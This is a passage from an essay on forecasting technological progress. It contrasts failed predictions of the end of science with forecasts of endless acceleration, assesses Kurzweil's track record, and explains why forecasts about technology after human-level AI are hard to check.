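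The molecular biologist Gunther Stent published *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* in 1969, soon after biologists had worked out the genetic code. He thought the great problems of his field were mostly solved. Within four years, researchers had learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, which started the biotechnology industry. Stent also argued that prosperity would end progress by weakening people's drive to achieve anything, and the discovery of gene splicing doesn't refute that argument.

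In *The End of Science* (1996), John Horgan argued that scientists would make no more discoveries as deep as evolution or quantum mechanics, although applied research would continue. Two years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is arguably as deep. But Horgan won a 2002 bet with the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020.

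These cases are weaker evidence against a plateau than they seem. People remember the declarations that failed better than those that held, such as geographers' statements that explorers had found all the continents. All three men were also writing mainly about science. If Michelson had been completely right, the twentieth century's technology would have been poorer, but invention would not have stopped. Engineers couldn't have built transistors or nuclear reactors, but the physics of 1894 was enough for power grids, cars and aeroplanes, which made up much of the great wave that Gordon describes.

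### Forecasts of unbroken acceleration

The opposite mistake, predicting endless acceleration, is at least as old. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and generalized this into a law of acceleration. In 1909, he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

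The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but argues that the next one's curve is always steeper, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. His forecast of further waves of technology is unusually clear, and parts of it are now old enough to test.

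Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and scored 86% of them as correct. Others have scored him lower. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false, including his prediction that people would have almost stopped using paper books.

His forecasts for AI look much better. Since 1999, he has predicted that machines will reach human level by 2029. In 2016, the median researcher's forecast was 32 years later than his, but the Metaculus estimate is now within a few years of it.

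In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected the next 25 years to bring as much technological progress as a century at the 2005 rate. Growth of 1% a year for a century would multiply total factor productivity (TFP) by 2.7, and American TFP has grown far less than that since 2005. A few years remain, but so far the acceleration he predicted has appeared in computing and not in technology as a whole.

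### Why long-range forecasts deserve less weight

Forecasters improve when they find out quickly whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute can compare its experts' predictions about AI tests with the results, and it reported in 2026 that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. Nobody can yet check predictions about technology after human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives in 2042, forecasts of technology thirty years later can't be checked until 2072.

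Short-range forecasters can also base their predictions on measurements. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when AI will replace human programmers by tracking how much AI speeds programmers up. They subtract 1 from that speed-up, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. If programmers were working 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5, and three doublings would take it to 4, meaning programmers would be working five times as fast. The three forecasters said in August that their timelines had hardly changed, and by November their group had issued another update in response to METR's report. Their forecasts may be wrong, but they can revise them when new evidence arrives. Forecasters have no trend to extend for the period after the transition.

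Forecasts can change greatly even on much simpler questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers in 2016 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, and that a survey three years later put the date at 2034.

Vaguely defined outcomes also make forecasts hard to check. AI Impacts asked about a tenfold rise in "the rate of global technological improvement", but there is no agreed way to measure that rate. Transistor counts, new drugs and productivity would each produce a different figure, so people in 2072 could still disagree about which forecasts were right.

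It's also unclear who the experts are. AI researchers know how their own systems work, but whether progress continues also depends on laboratories, factories and governments. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society stem more from beliefs about history and technological change than from technical knowledge. Economists have studied growth for longer, but all their data come from a world in which people did the inventing. Few respondents in any of these surveys have probably thought much about what happens after the burst.

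Survey designers could ask researchers to assume that a tenfold burst of progress has happened and to estimate how much progress the fastest decade of the following century would bring compared with that burst. The illustrative numbers at the start imply answers of a twentieth as much for a plateau, half as much for slowing progress, and the same amount for further waves.
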